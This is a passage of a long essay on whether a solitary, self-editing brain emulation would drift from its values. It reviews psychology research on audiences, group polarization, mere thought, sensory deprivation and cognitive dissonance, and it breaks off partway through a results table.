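Festinger and his colleagues expected this reaction only under certain conditions, one of which was that the believer had the support of other believers. They thought someone alone could hardly hold out against such plain evidence, whereas members of a group could reassure one another. This predicts that a solitary believer will give up a disproved belief. That would be good for the emulation, because nobody would be there to help it explain away an edit that had plainly failed.

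However, the prediction covers only beliefs that events can clearly refute, such as Martin's belief that a flood would come on a particular date. The mathematician's belief that it is better off with less guilt involves no such date, and the number of finished pages, which the mathematician looks at as evidence, keeps going up.

The historical account is also in serious doubt. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, had announced the prophecy to editors and publishers, and a magazine printed his letter in September 1954. The researchers' notes describe him and another member working hard to win over five visiting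 teenagers. The group dissolved soon after the flood failed to arrive. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

The researchers also interfered a great deal. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he criticized her first explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech, saying he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Martin wrote the message that explained the missing flood only after Riecken went back inside and declared his doubts gone.

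Kelly's evidence on the early recruiting and the interference is strong, but his evidence on members' private beliefs is weaker because much of it is the absence of later statements. He found that Martin's later books never defend the prophecy and that the Laugheads never promoted it again, but people can stop mentioning an embarrassing belief without giving it up. He found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. He also counts Hardyck and Braden's 1962 study of a Pentecostal group as a failure to replicate the book's findings. That group did not try to win converts, but its members kept believing. The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails*, a news article with the same title as the book, calls his refutation "relatively narrow" and quotes a historian who wanted more examples and evidence. But *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on cognitive dissonance theory, accepts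 the archival work and adds that studies of fraternity hazing don't find that harsher initiations make groups more united.

The case of Martin's group is therefore no longer evidence that company sustains a disproved belief, or that a believer without company would abandon one sooner. The second claim may still be true, but it is not reliable enough to use when judging how safe a solitary emulation would be.

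Laughead's speech is more useful than the story built around it. He made his most defiant declaration of faith to a man he respected who was begging him for reassurance. Within about a year, he suggested to the same UFO magazine that perhaps only their spirits had been lifted. The listener seems to have prompted the declaration, which did not bind Laughead for long.

### Picturing someone who would disapprove

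The psychologist Mark Baldwin ran some of the best-known experiments on whether just picturing someone can change how people react and how they judge themselves. In one, published with John Holmes in 1987, women pictured either two friends from campus or two older relatives. Later, in what seemed to be a separate study, they read a sexually permissive story, and those who had pictured their relatives said they enjoyed it less.

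In a 1990 paper subtitled "My advisor and the pope are watching me from the back of my mind", Baldwin and two colleagues showed graduate students a face too briefly for them to notice it. The students then rated their own research ideas lower after the scowling face of their department head than after the friendly face of someone else. In a second experiment, Catholic women rated themselves lower after the disapproving face of the Pope, but a stranger's disapproving face had no such effect.

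If these results are right, an imagined audience can affect people, but only when they care about its opinion. The mathematician's family would certainly be such an audience at the start. But the experiments were small, the effects they studied lasted minutes, and psychologists have since disputed many findings that rely on images shown too briefly to notice. The women who pictured their relatives would also presumably see them again.

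Researchers have done more work on "watching eyes", the claim that even a picture of eyes makes people behave better. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* notes that people give more when they know others will learn of their choices, but in its own experiment artificial signs of being watched made no difference. It also lists games played after long exposure to pictures of eyes among those that did not show the effect. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) also failed to reproduce the effect in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*.

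Some evidence does support an effect of watching eyes. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* cites a meta-analysis in which pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour in humans, and adds that the effect seems to depend on whether being watched could have real consequences. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* reports that people who only imagined eyes gave more to a charity, though not to a stranger. On balance, real publicity changes behaviour fairly reliably, while a mere reminder of it has a weak effect or none.

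Some good behaviour shouldn't need an audience. *Watching eyes effect*, another study of imagined eyes, distinguishes between generosity that comes from empathy and generosity meant to earn a reputation or avoid punishment, and holds that signs of an observer affect only the second kind. The mathematician's kindness to its family was probably a mixture of the two. Solitude would remove the part that depended on being seen, and the rest would survive until the emulation edited it.

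### The edit log and its readers

Whether the emulation's log of its edits can stand in for an audience depends on who is going to read it.

If only the emulation will ever read the log, it resembles the unsigned sheet in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. It might feel public at first, since a person who has lived among others may find it hard not to half imagine a reader when writing anything permanent. I doubt this feeling would last for years in a mind that knows nobody is there. The log would still be useful as a memory, because it would make it harder for the emulation to believe it had always wanted what it wants now. The emulation may also use the log to infer what kind of person it is, which doesn't require an audience.

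A file that the family might open, like the mathematician's yearly accounts, is a little better, but it is easy to stop writing for readers who might never open it.

Unlike an imagined reader, a reader who is certain to open the log on a known date will eventually make the emulation's choices public. The emulation can remain solitary until then, because nobody has to send it a message. This arrangement should preserve some accountability, but no experiment has tested a delay of ten years. It also gives the emulation a reason to write for the reader and leave out whatever looks bad, so the software should write the log automatically.

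An expected reader restrains the emulation only while it cares what that reader thinks. Deutsch and Gerard describe a person's expectations of himself as a pressure he has internalized, often from having won his parents' approval, and say that failing to meet them brings anxiety or guilt. The mathematician can turn guilt down, and might then not mind knowing that its sister will read the log in the tenth year and be horrified.

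### An audience that holds back and one that holds fast

An audience can keep a person on a bad course or stop them from starting one. Deutsch and Gerard say that groups can "buttress" a member's integrity as well as undermine it. *Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments on cheating, offers some evidence of both effects. People who felt committed to other people behaved slightly more dishonestly, while people who committed themselves to a norm, for example by signing an oath, behaved slightly more honestly. A solitary emulation would have nobody to cheat for, but it could still commit itself to a norm by signing an oath.

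The lock-in should weaken considerably. Nobody remembers what the emulation said last year, it has no reputation to lose by changing its mind, and nobody pushes it towards stronger justifications by asking it to defend its edits. The private part of commitment remains. It was a little under half of the total effect in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, and a permanent log may add to it. The evidence is moderate, since it rests largely on that one small experiment on judging the lengths of lines, which did remove the audience. The private part is a form of wanting to be consistent, but some psychologists have argued that people who justify themselves only want to look consistent to others. If they are right, even less would remain.

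The restraint should weaken too, and probably more, because no one else is there to disapprove. The emulation can imagine its sister's disapproval, but it also has to imagine her arguments, and it can make her give in sooner than the real sister would have. There is only weak evidence that imagined people restrain anyone for long, and it comes from volunteers who could not edit the feelings that made those people matter to them.

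Self-editing is also likely to weaken restraint more than lock-in. The mathematician has a reason to remove its guilt towards the family, because the guilt takes up working hours. It has no such reason to remove its pride in having stuck to its plan, which doesn't slow the work and may speed it up. No experiment bears on this, but an emulation that edits only the feelings that get in its way could lose most of the restraint an audience provided and keep some of the lock-in. A promise to a reader who will certainly come would help, provided the emulation makes it before the first edit and leaves alone the feelings that give it force.

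## Polarization in groups and in solitary thought

An audience mostly holds people to positions they have already taken, but discussion among like-minded people can make their positions more extreme. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them. Psychologists call this group polarization, and it is the "extremity shift" on McCauley and Moskalenko's list. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) report in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that more than 200 studies have found it. It also occurs when the stakes are high. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, juries tend to move towards harsher or more lenient verdicts after deliberating.

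The direction of polarization depends on where the group starts. Psychologists thought at first that groups made people reckless, because volunteers who discussed whether someone should take a gamble became more in favour of it. Later experiments showed that groups which started out cautious became more cautious. Polarization could therefore make a kind person kinder. Whether it would make an emulation's values drift depends on which of its leanings get stronger.

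### Comparison and one-sided arguments

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization, and only one clearly requires other people. According to the social comparison account, people like to be a little better than average in whatever direction their group admires. A man who believes he is unusually worried about pollution joins a discussion, finds that everyone else is just as worried, and has to worry more to stay above average. If the others do the same, the whole group becomes more worried. Experimenters have produced this shift without any discussion, just by showing people how others had answered.

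According to the persuasive arguments account, like-minded people become more extreme because they give one another new reasons for what they already think. Suppose four people distrust a new drug, each for two reasons that the others haven't thought of. They will mostly voice reasons that support their view, so each may leave with eight. In some experiments, people also became more extreme when they met new arguments without learning where anyone else stood. This can be sensible, since additional reasons for a weak preference may justify a stronger one.

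Both accounts have lasted, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, which cites Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the research. Isenberg found support for each and concluded that the two processes work together, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. This contradicts Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison provides the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. Sieber and Ziegler (2019), in *Group Polarization Revisited*, found that arguments matter more when people are able and motivated to think hard, while the group's average position matters more when they are not.

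A solitary emulation has no peers to outdo. The mathematician can remember how devoted its colleagues were to their work, but they won't become more devoted in response, so the mutual escalation cannot start. Other proposed causes of group polarization would also disappear, because they require other people. For example, Turner and Smaldino suggest in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* that extremists are harder to persuade than moderates, so that discussion draws the group towards them.

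People can, however, produce one-sided arguments alone. Sieber and Ziegler would also expect arguments to have the most effect on a thinker like an emulated mathematician with years to spare. But the emulation starts with only its own two reasons and has nobody to supply the other six.

### Saying the same thing again

Brauer and colleagues suspected that some group polarization comes from what people say in a discussion, regardless of what they hear. In an earlier experiment, Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) had asked people to state their attitudes to political issues, some more often than others. The more often people stated an attitude, the more extreme it became. The researchers suspected that silently evaluating something repeatedly would have the same effect.

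Brauer and colleagues separated the effects of speaking and listening by putting 140 students into groups of four whose members agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, each speaking for thirty seconds on an assigned issue. After fifteen meetings, a student might have given his opinion on one issue six times and on another not at all. The researchers measured how far each attitude lay from neutral, on a scale that ran to 14. After adjusting for the students' initial attitudes, the average was 5.81 on issues they had discussed and 4.84 on the others.

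Each time a student stated an opinion, it moved about 0.09 points further from neutral. How often others spoke about the issue had no reliable effect, but each additional person who spoke about it added about 0.21 points, a result just short of statistical significance. The students stated an opinion on each shared issue 2.6 times on average, so their own repetition accounts for very roughly a quarter of the gap between the issues they discussed and those they didn't.

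The students still had listeners, and repetition had its largest effect in groups whose members took up one another's arguments. In a second experiment, the researchers told some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so, and repetition polarized the first set of groups more. An emulation that keeps writing that guilt wastes its working hours would be repeating an argument that nobody else takes up. Rereading its notes would be a poor substitute, if hearing one person many times does as little as it did for the students.

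### Mere thought

The psychologist Abraham Tesser found that people's views can become more extreme without any discussion. In a 1973 experiment with Sadler, he gave volunteers a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then either let them think about the partner or distracted them. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more, and the dislikeable one less, than those who were distracted. Experimenters have since found this "mere thought" effect with paintings, political issues, risky actions and people's views of themselves, usually after a few minutes of thought.

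Tesser's explanation was that thinking makes our beliefs about a thing more consistent. If we dislike a colleague, we remember his rudeness, imagine other faults to match, and dismiss his one generous act as showing off. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, tested part of this on 64 volunteers, using fictitious people described by four or eight adjectives. Thinking made a clear difference with four adjectives but no reliable difference with eight. This fits the idea that a short description leaves more room for the thinker's own additions.

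The effect occurs only under certain conditions. Lu (2015) reviews them in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, and several are relevant to the emulation.

- Knowledge helps. Women in one experiment polarized about fashion but not about football, and men did the opposite. Later results on how much people need to know were less consistent.
- Having the thing in front of you weakens the effect, presumably because it contradicts what you make up about it.
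- Conflicting values weaken it, as does an audience with attitudes of its own.
- People who enjoy thinking polarize less than others when an experimenter tells them to think, but more than others when they simply have time.

The mathematician knows its family well, they are not there to contradict it, and it presumably thinks without being told to. These conditions favour polarization. Because it already loves them, it should become fonder of them if it does nothing but think about them, and perhaps quicker to forget what irritated it about them. The person who went into isolation might find this change a little embarrassing but would hardly reject it.

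The danger is greater for attitudes that edits have already made more one-sided. At the start, the mathematician wants both the proof and to be a good brother, and this conflict should restrain its thinking about either. Once it has removed its loneliness and lowered its guilt, much of the conflict is gone. Thinking about its promises might then make them seem steadily more pointless, whereas a year earlier the same thinking would have kept reminding it of reasons to care. Nobody has tested this, but it follows fairly directly from the finding about conflicting values.

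The mere thought effect also has a natural limit. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, found that the effect depends partly on how confident people are in their thoughts, and that it can reverse when they have too much time. This is reassuring for a mind with decades to think. But if lost confidence is what stops the process, an emulation that found its self-doubt unpleasant and turned it down might keep polarizing for longer. Reducing its boredom might have the same result, since boredom is one reason people stop revisiting the same thoughts.

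The evidence for mere thought comes from decades of experiments, but most were small and tracked attitudes for minutes, often towards things the volunteers had no reason to care about. They show that an attitude can become more extreme without company, but not how extreme it would become over a year.

### Guesses remembered as facts

Lu wanted to explain how lone terrorists could radicalize without a steady supply of propaganda. He suspected that they start from a few moderately bad things they know about their victims, guess at worse things, and later forget that they were guessing.

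He described students at an unnamed foreign university to 115 American students, using nine mildly negative descriptions and three mildly positive ones. About half of the Americans then rated how likely the foreign students were to also have twelve more extreme traits, six good and six bad. The rest solved algebra problems. On a scale from −5 to 5, attitudes toward the foreign students averaged −2.67 among those who had rated the traits and −1.91 among the others, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Those who had rated the traits were also much more likely to misremember the extreme bad traits as part of the original information than the extreme good ones.

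This is only partly self-radicalization. The volunteers did the guessing, but the researcher came up with the traits, including "They exploit others for personal gain". The algebra group also had less time to think about the foreigners, so some of the difference may be the ordinary effect of mere thought. Lu tested memory after attitudes, so the dislike could have produced the false memories, although he cites earlier work in which the memory errors came first.

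If Lu is right, the mathematician could easily do this to itself. It might wonder whether its sister ever really understood its work, and years later remember that she never did. It couldn't ask her whether that was true. A written record would help if it separated what the emulation had observed from what it had supposed.

### Reasoning without an opponent

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that careful reasoning often fails to correct all this when people reason alone. They think human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to persuade others and judge what they say. On this view, people are biased and rather lazy when they produce reasons for their own side, because in ordinary life somebody else will point out the weak ones. They are more demanding of other people's reasons.

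Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Usually only about one person in ten solves the standard version alone, but in a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about three quarters of small discussion groups solved it. In later experiments, Mercier and his colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if they were someone else's. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument.

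The theory's evolutionary part is hard to test, and critics have replied that reasoning is also useful for planning, which people do alone. A group member can demonstrate the puzzle's right answer to the rest, but can't demonstrate how much guilt a person should feel. Some people also reason extremely well alone. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, and his approach eventually succeeded. But the proof he announced in 1993 contained a serious gap, which emerged only when another mathematician, Nick Katz, was checking the manuscript.

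Our mathematician might reason as well as Wiles about its theorem but much worse about changes to itself. A patient person or a program can check whether each step of a proof follows. An argument for lowering its guilt can't be checked that way, so having no one to argue back matters more.

The way the emulation thinks might affect how polarized its attitudes become. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005) summarizes earlier research as suggesting that merely thinking about something polarizes attitudes, while analysing one's reasons makes them more moderate, though this varies with the person. So it may be worth requiring the emulation to write out its reasons before each edit, but that would be less useful if it wrote only the reasons in favour.

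The emulation could also try to imagine its critics. Rebollar (2022), in *Lionizing those who Agree and Demonizing those who Disagree*, had people attribute personality traits to supporters and opponents of legal abortion, while a comparison group listed synonyms for traits. Describing the two sides made attitudes towards both more extreme. An emulation that imagines the people who would object to its edits may similarly end up with a low opinion of them without understanding their objections any better. It seems safer to imagine what they would say than what they are like. Books by people who disagreed with it would be better still, because those people wrote their own arguments, but the emulation would have to choose to read them and would get no response to its counterarguments.

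Some of its values may also be poorly defended. According to Foster (1968), the psychologist William McGuire thought that people who avoid hearing a belief attacked never develop arguments for it, so the belief is easily overturned when it is attacked. Few people have had to argue that they should care about their family. If the mathematician starts to argue against caring, it may be surprised to find that it has no arguments for it.

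### Isolation and persuasion

Isolation deprives the emulation of other people's arguments, but it might also make a mind easier to change. Fear of this led to the sensory-deprivation experiments at McGill University in Montreal. In 1951, according to Canada's History, defence officials and scientists from Canada, Britain and the United States met to discuss brainwashing. The psychologist Donald Hebb later recalled that Soviet methods seemed to be producing "some peculiar changes of attitude", and that isolation from perception was one possible cause.

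Time's *Twilight of the Brain* gave the public a milder account of Hebb's isolation research, presenting it as a way to understand why men watching radar screens miss things. It described students earning $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle, wearing goggles that let through only a foggy glow and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. Hebb's team also played students recorded arguments for telepathy, ghosts and other psychic phenomena. The isolated students moved further towards belief than students who heard the same recordings in normal conditions.

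One interpretation is that the isolated students were starved of stimulation and welcomed any they could get. Some asked to hear very dull recordings again and again. Another is that long monotony makes it hard to think, so people can't argue back. Later results fit neither interpretation perfectly. In one experiment, confined volunteers changed their attitudes more than others and thought better of the propaganda, but didn't remember it any better. The change was largest in people who thought in concrete terms and smallest in abstract thinkers, so a mathematician might be somewhat less susceptible. *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), by contrast, reports that deprivation did not increase persuasion. The belief under attack was one that nearly everyone in the culture takes for granted, so the volunteers may have had few counterarguments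 for isolation to disrupt.

The setting also affected people. Orne and Scheibe (1964) gave volunteers a release form to sign, showed them a "panic button", and had them sit for four hours in an ordinary, well-lit room. These volunteers showed more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation than a group who were told they were the controls. If expecting to be disturbed can disturb people, isolation probably did not cause everything that happened in the cubicles.

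Little of this applies directly to the emulated mathematician. Someone had to play the recordings to the students, and nobody will play any to the emulation. The emulation also need not be deprived of sensation, since it could have a simulated garden with birds. To the extent that hunger for stimulation made the students persuadable, lowering the emulation's boredom should reduce the effect. If the cause was muddled thinking, lowering boredom would not help by itself, and might even let the emulation tolerate monotonous surroundings that were harming its judgement.

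Unfreezing, as Moskalenko and McCauley list it, involves the loss of company rather than sensation. The term comes from Kurt Lewin, who described change as unfreezing an old pattern, moving to a new one and freezing again. Losing company seems to loosen the old pattern in two ways. Someone who has just lost a wife or a job is lonely and distressed, which gives him a reason to look for something new. He has also lost the people who treated his old views as obvious.

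The mathematician can remove its loneliness, and with it much of the motive to replace the people who shared its old views. Those people would still be gone, and the emulation may be less likely to notice their absence than a lonely person would. Case histories don't show whether the distress or the lost company does more to change people, because the two occur together. With no comrades to supply new ideas or confirm its own, the emulation could stay unsettled for a long time without moving in any particular direction.

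### What solitude removes from *Sliders*

The philosopher Pete Mandik's short story *Sliders*, written as a letter from the future, describes people who can adjust their moods with a mental dial. Early users are proud of their restraint, but later ones form underground groups that look for extreme experiences, and members goad each other to go further. When someone proposes combining erotic pleasure with fear and torment, the others can turn down any revulsion they might naturally feel. Some of them are soon committing elaborate murders.

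A solitary emulation would have nobody to goad it or suggest what to try next, nobody to impress, and nobody to murder. It could still turn down its own revulsion. In ordinary groups, disgust limits how far people will follow one another. Mandik's groups become much worse than ordinary ones because their members goad one another and can also remove that limit.

The story also contains a disaster that doesn't depend on a group. During a trial, a prisoner with his willpower set nearly to maximum has a sudden whim to walk across North America. He sets off in unsuitable shoes, ignores a sprained ankle and dies at the finish, while the researchers watch and don't intervene. An emulation wouldn't suffer these physical injuries, but the mathematician's project could go wrong in much the same way, with the emulation pursuing a goal it chose for itself and nothing left to interrupt it.

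Other people are sometimes a safeguard in the story. Couples review each other's adjustments once a week, and the app locks users out when their settings approach a fatal level. Some of the murderers fail to turn down their remorse in time and are overcome by it. Mandik invented these details, so they aren't evidence of how often real remorse would return.

### Lost pressure and lost dissent

How much solitude protects an emulation from polarization depends on whom it would otherwise have talked to. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which each group contained two subgroups of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. After discussion the two sides had moved much closer together, and the usual polarization still occurred but was small by comparison. Solitude therefore removes a push towards the extreme when a person leaves a like-minded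 group, but it may also remove a moderating influence when the group was divided.

Dissent doesn't always moderate people. Wippell's *What Drives Polarization* summarizes experiments in which Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu used a language model to write counterarguments tailored to each person. Whether these softened or hardened people's views depended a good deal on how the arguments were put. Organized discussions tend to bring people together when they follow rules of fair deliberation, but do so much less reliably without them. A family's objections to someone's life choices rarely follow any rules, but even a badly put objection shows that somebody objects, which the mathematician has no other way of finding out.

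The mathematician's colleagues would have encouraged the work, and its sister would have complained about it. For such a person, losing the dissent probably matters more than losing the pressure, so solitude looks worse than company. Someone leaving Mandik's underground would do much better alone. A panel of running copies might restore some argument, but the emulation would no longer be solitary, and copies of one mind may well agree with one another.

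Group polarization would vanish in strict solitude, almost by definition. The experiments on comparison support this, since other people's positions moved the participants. Polarization through private thought would remain. There is fairly good evidence that it happens, but almost none on whether it continues for years. It would probably be slower than in a like-minded group, because one mind supplies fewer new arguments and nobody repeats them back. It might still go further in the end if the emulation edits away the doubt, boredom and competing attachments that normally stop it.

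## Dissonance reduction after a chosen edit

Private thought can make an attitude more extreme before a person acts on it, whereas dissonance reduction begins after they act. Leon Festinger, who published the theory in 1957, held that contradictory thoughts cause discomfort and that people try to relieve it.

Dissonance arises when someone acts against her own attitude and regards the act as her choice, so she can't blame anyone else. She feels uncomfortable, then changes her attitude to fit the act because the act is already done. She could also make amends, and Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, cite research on people who instead play down the matter or deny responsibility for it.

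The theory fits the mathematician best between its second and third edits, when it has stopped writing the yearly accounts but still feels guilty about it. Nobody told it to stop, and it could start again, but it tells itself that nobody is there to read an account anyway. It already knew the accounts might go unread when it promised to write them, but now it uses that as an excuse.

Dissonance may be a bigger problem for a solitary editor than for a biological human, but the argument for this relies on an effect of free choice that now looks doubtful. Many psychologists came to believe that the discomfort of dissonance depends on having chosen freely. If it does, an emulation that chooses every one of its edits should justify its past more energetically than a human, who can often say that a boss or a spouse insisted.

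### Three standard experiments

Festinger and James Carlsmith published the most famous experiment in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. The experimenter then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next volunteer that the tasks had been enjoyable. Later, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks really were, from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid one dollar, −0.05 among those paid twenty, and −0.45 among those who had not lied. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Dissonance* that twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie but one dollar was not, so the students paid one dollar had to find the tasks more interesting.

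Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. In the induced-compliance design, they had volunteers write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they were free to refuse and just telling others to write it.

In the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants only have to make a choice. Brehm asked women to rate eight household products, let each woman choose one of two to keep, and then had her rate them all again. The chosen product's rating usually rose and the rejected one's fell. When the two had started close together, the gap between them grew by 0.85 points on an eight-point scale, compared with 0.37 when one had been rated clearly higher. According to dissonance theory, this is because someone who picks one of two nearly equal things has to give up everything good about the other.

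The third design concerns effort. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited 63 women for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and some did nothing. All then heard a deliberately tedious recording of the group. The women who took the embarrassing test gave the discussion a total rating of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after none. Presumably they found it unpleasant to think they had suffered for something worthless.

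Each of the three experiments resembles part of the emulation's life. Lowering its guilt goes against its own attitude. Keeping or undoing an edit is a choice between two versions of itself that may be almost equally good. Years of isolation are like a very long initiation. In all three experiments, however, someone else suggested the act to the participants.

### Choices that reveal a preference

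Free choice would be the most useful design here because no one is asked to say anything untrue. But Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw in it in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, more than fifty years after Brehm's experiment.

Suppose a man rates two paintings six out of ten, but his ratings are imprecise and he actually likes the first slightly more. If he has to choose between them, he will probably take the first. When he rates them again, the first will probably score slightly higher and the second slightly lower, because he already preferred the first. His choice revealed a preference that his first ratings didn't show. Across many people, the average rating of the chosen paintings will rise and that of the rejected ones will fall, even though nobody has changed their mind.

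One way to check is to have people rate everything twice before they choose. The items they later choose still rise between the first rating and the second, though the choice can't have affected either rating. To show that choosing changes preferences, a study has to find a larger rise when people choose between the two ratings.

Chen and Risen overstated the problem somewhat. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi say that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as it stands, and that the spread also appears in designs that should be free of the flaw. In "blind" choice, for instance, volunteers pick between options they can't see and only afterwards learn what they picked. Such a choice can't reveal a preference, but people still come to like what they picked a little more, though not when a computer picks for them.

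Studies that correct for the flaw have produced mixed results. Holden (2009), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, had people compare the items directly. He found no change after a choice between unequal items and perhaps a weak one after a choice between equal items. But a 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 studies that controlled for the flaw and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing something probably makes people like it more, though by less than the older experiments suggested.

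This part of the evidence should worry the emulation most, because it concerns real choices between similar options and the effect seems to survive the correction. However, the volunteers were mostly rating things like snacks, pictures or holidays, and an emulation deciding whether to keep an edit has far more information and more at stake.

### Whether anyone has to be watching

In 1971, James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma proposed that the volunteers in these experiments were only managing how they looked to the researchers, not relieving private discomfort. A student who has called a task enjoyable for one dollar will seem willing to lie for very little money if he then tells the same researchers that it was dull, so he says it wasn't too bad. On this account, his opinion of the task doesn't change. If they were right, dissonance reduction would disappear in solitude.

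They had some support. Tedeschi and his colleagues later connected volunteers to a machine that supposedly detected their true attitudes, and the usual shift in attitude shrank or disappeared. People who expect a machine to expose a false answer have a reason to be honest. But an intimidating machine also gives people something else to blame for their unease, so they may not need to change their attitudes. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1984 experiment by Stults and colleagues as showing that attitudes still change once people are familiar with such a source of unease.

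A better test is to remove the audience for the act itself. In one of Eddie Harmon-Jones and his colleagues' 1996 experiments, students drank a fruit drink spoiled with vinegar, wrote a sentence saying that they liked it, then crumpled the paper and threw it away. They also believed that their later ratings of the drink were anonymous. The experimenter had reminded some students that they were free to write whatever they wanted, and had simply told the others to praise the drink. The students reminded of their freedom rated it higher. Self-presentation doesn't explain this difference very well, because the students had no audience to impress.

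However, the discarded sentence is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Two further experiments in the same series had only 20 and 22 volunteers, according to Sleegers and colleagues' list of earlier studies. The argument also depends on a difference between people who had a choice and people who didn't, and a much larger study later did not find that difference.

The larger study is a problem for Tedeschi's self-presentation account too, because that account also predicts a bigger shift after a free choice. Someone who freely agreed to argue for a policy looks more inconsistent if he then condemns it than someone who was following instructions. It seems more likely than not that some of the attitude change is private, but the experiments that tested this directly were too small to settle it.

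### Deleting the memory or the discomfort

An emulation could edit its memory of what it did and the discomfort this causes, which people mostly cannot do. These edits would stop dissonance reduction only if the process depends on that memory or discomfort.

In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and his colleagues gave a version of Brehm's experiment to patients with amnesia. The patients ranked art prints, chose between pairs of them and ranked them again. They could not remember which prints they had chosen, but the chosen and rejected prints moved apart in their rankings about as much as they did for healthy volunteers. If choosing did change their preferences, deleting the memory of an edit would not restore an emulation's old attitude, and the emulation would find that it cared less about its promises but not know why.

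Chen and Risen's objection still applies to the experiment even though the patients had amnesia. A patient who already preferred one print would choose it and later rank it higher, even if he had forgotten the choice and never changed his mind. *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* lists this experiment among the free-choice studies that the objection leaves ambiguous. In 2014, Moti Salti and his colleagues added controls for the flaw and tested healthy people's memory of their choices. With those controls, the change in preference was strongly correlated with remembering the choice. This suggests that memory matters, although people may also remember their choices better when they care about the items.

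If dissonance reduction depends on remembering the choice, an emulation that deleted its record of an edit might feel less need to justify it. But it would also lose its best chance of noticing that it had changed, so deleting the record would be a poor way to prevent drift.

The evidence on discomfort comes from experiments with pills. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a harmless capsule, told some of them that it would make them tense, and then had them all write essays against their own opinions. Those who expected to feel tense hardly changed their attitudes, presumably because they blamed the capsule for feeling bad. Four years later, Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves used real drugs but told everyone they were placebos. Among students who had freely agreed to write, a sedative largely removed the attitude change and a stimulant increased it. With the stimulant, even students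 who had no choice changed their attitudes somewhat.

Both experiments had about ten people in each condition, so the pattern is more useful as a guide to the theory than as an established fact. A change of attitude also may not indicate discomfort. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, report that the language model GPT-4o changed its stated attitudes after writing an essay, and changed them more when it had apparently chosen which essay to write. Critics attribute this to the text the model had just produced.

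If the drug results are right, the mathematician's third edit, which turned down its guilt, leaves it with much less reason to persuade itself that the accounts don't matter. People can rarely make this kind of change to themselves. The mathematician may go on sincerely believing that it ought to write the accounts, and feel little when it doesn't. If asked, it could state its original values correctly. It has still drifted, just as a person who is no longer bothered by breaking a promise to his family has changed in what he cares about, whatever he says about promises.

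So an emulation can edit away the discomfort faster than it can change its mind. This could weaken dissonance reduction while still leaving the original person with just as much to object to. Edits for productivity might have the opposite effect. An emulation that made itself more alert to get through more pages would be a little like the students on the stimulant, and it might justify its past more readily.

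### Thirty-nine laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues ran by far the largest test of the induced-compliance design. Researchers in 39 laboratories across 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and 3,822 of them remained in the main comparison. The team published its plan before collecting data, so it could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

In nearly all the laboratories, the supposed topic was a large increase in tuition fees. Most students had given their opinion of it in a survey at least a week earlier. In the laboratory, students did an unrelated task and then learned that a university committee wanted arguments. Two groups were to argue only in favour of the increase. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that they were free to refuse, and they signed a form saying that they understood this, while the other group was simply told to begin. A third group was also free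 to refuse but suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

| What the students did | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Rise in support since the survey | How conflicted they felt (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
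| Argued for it on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
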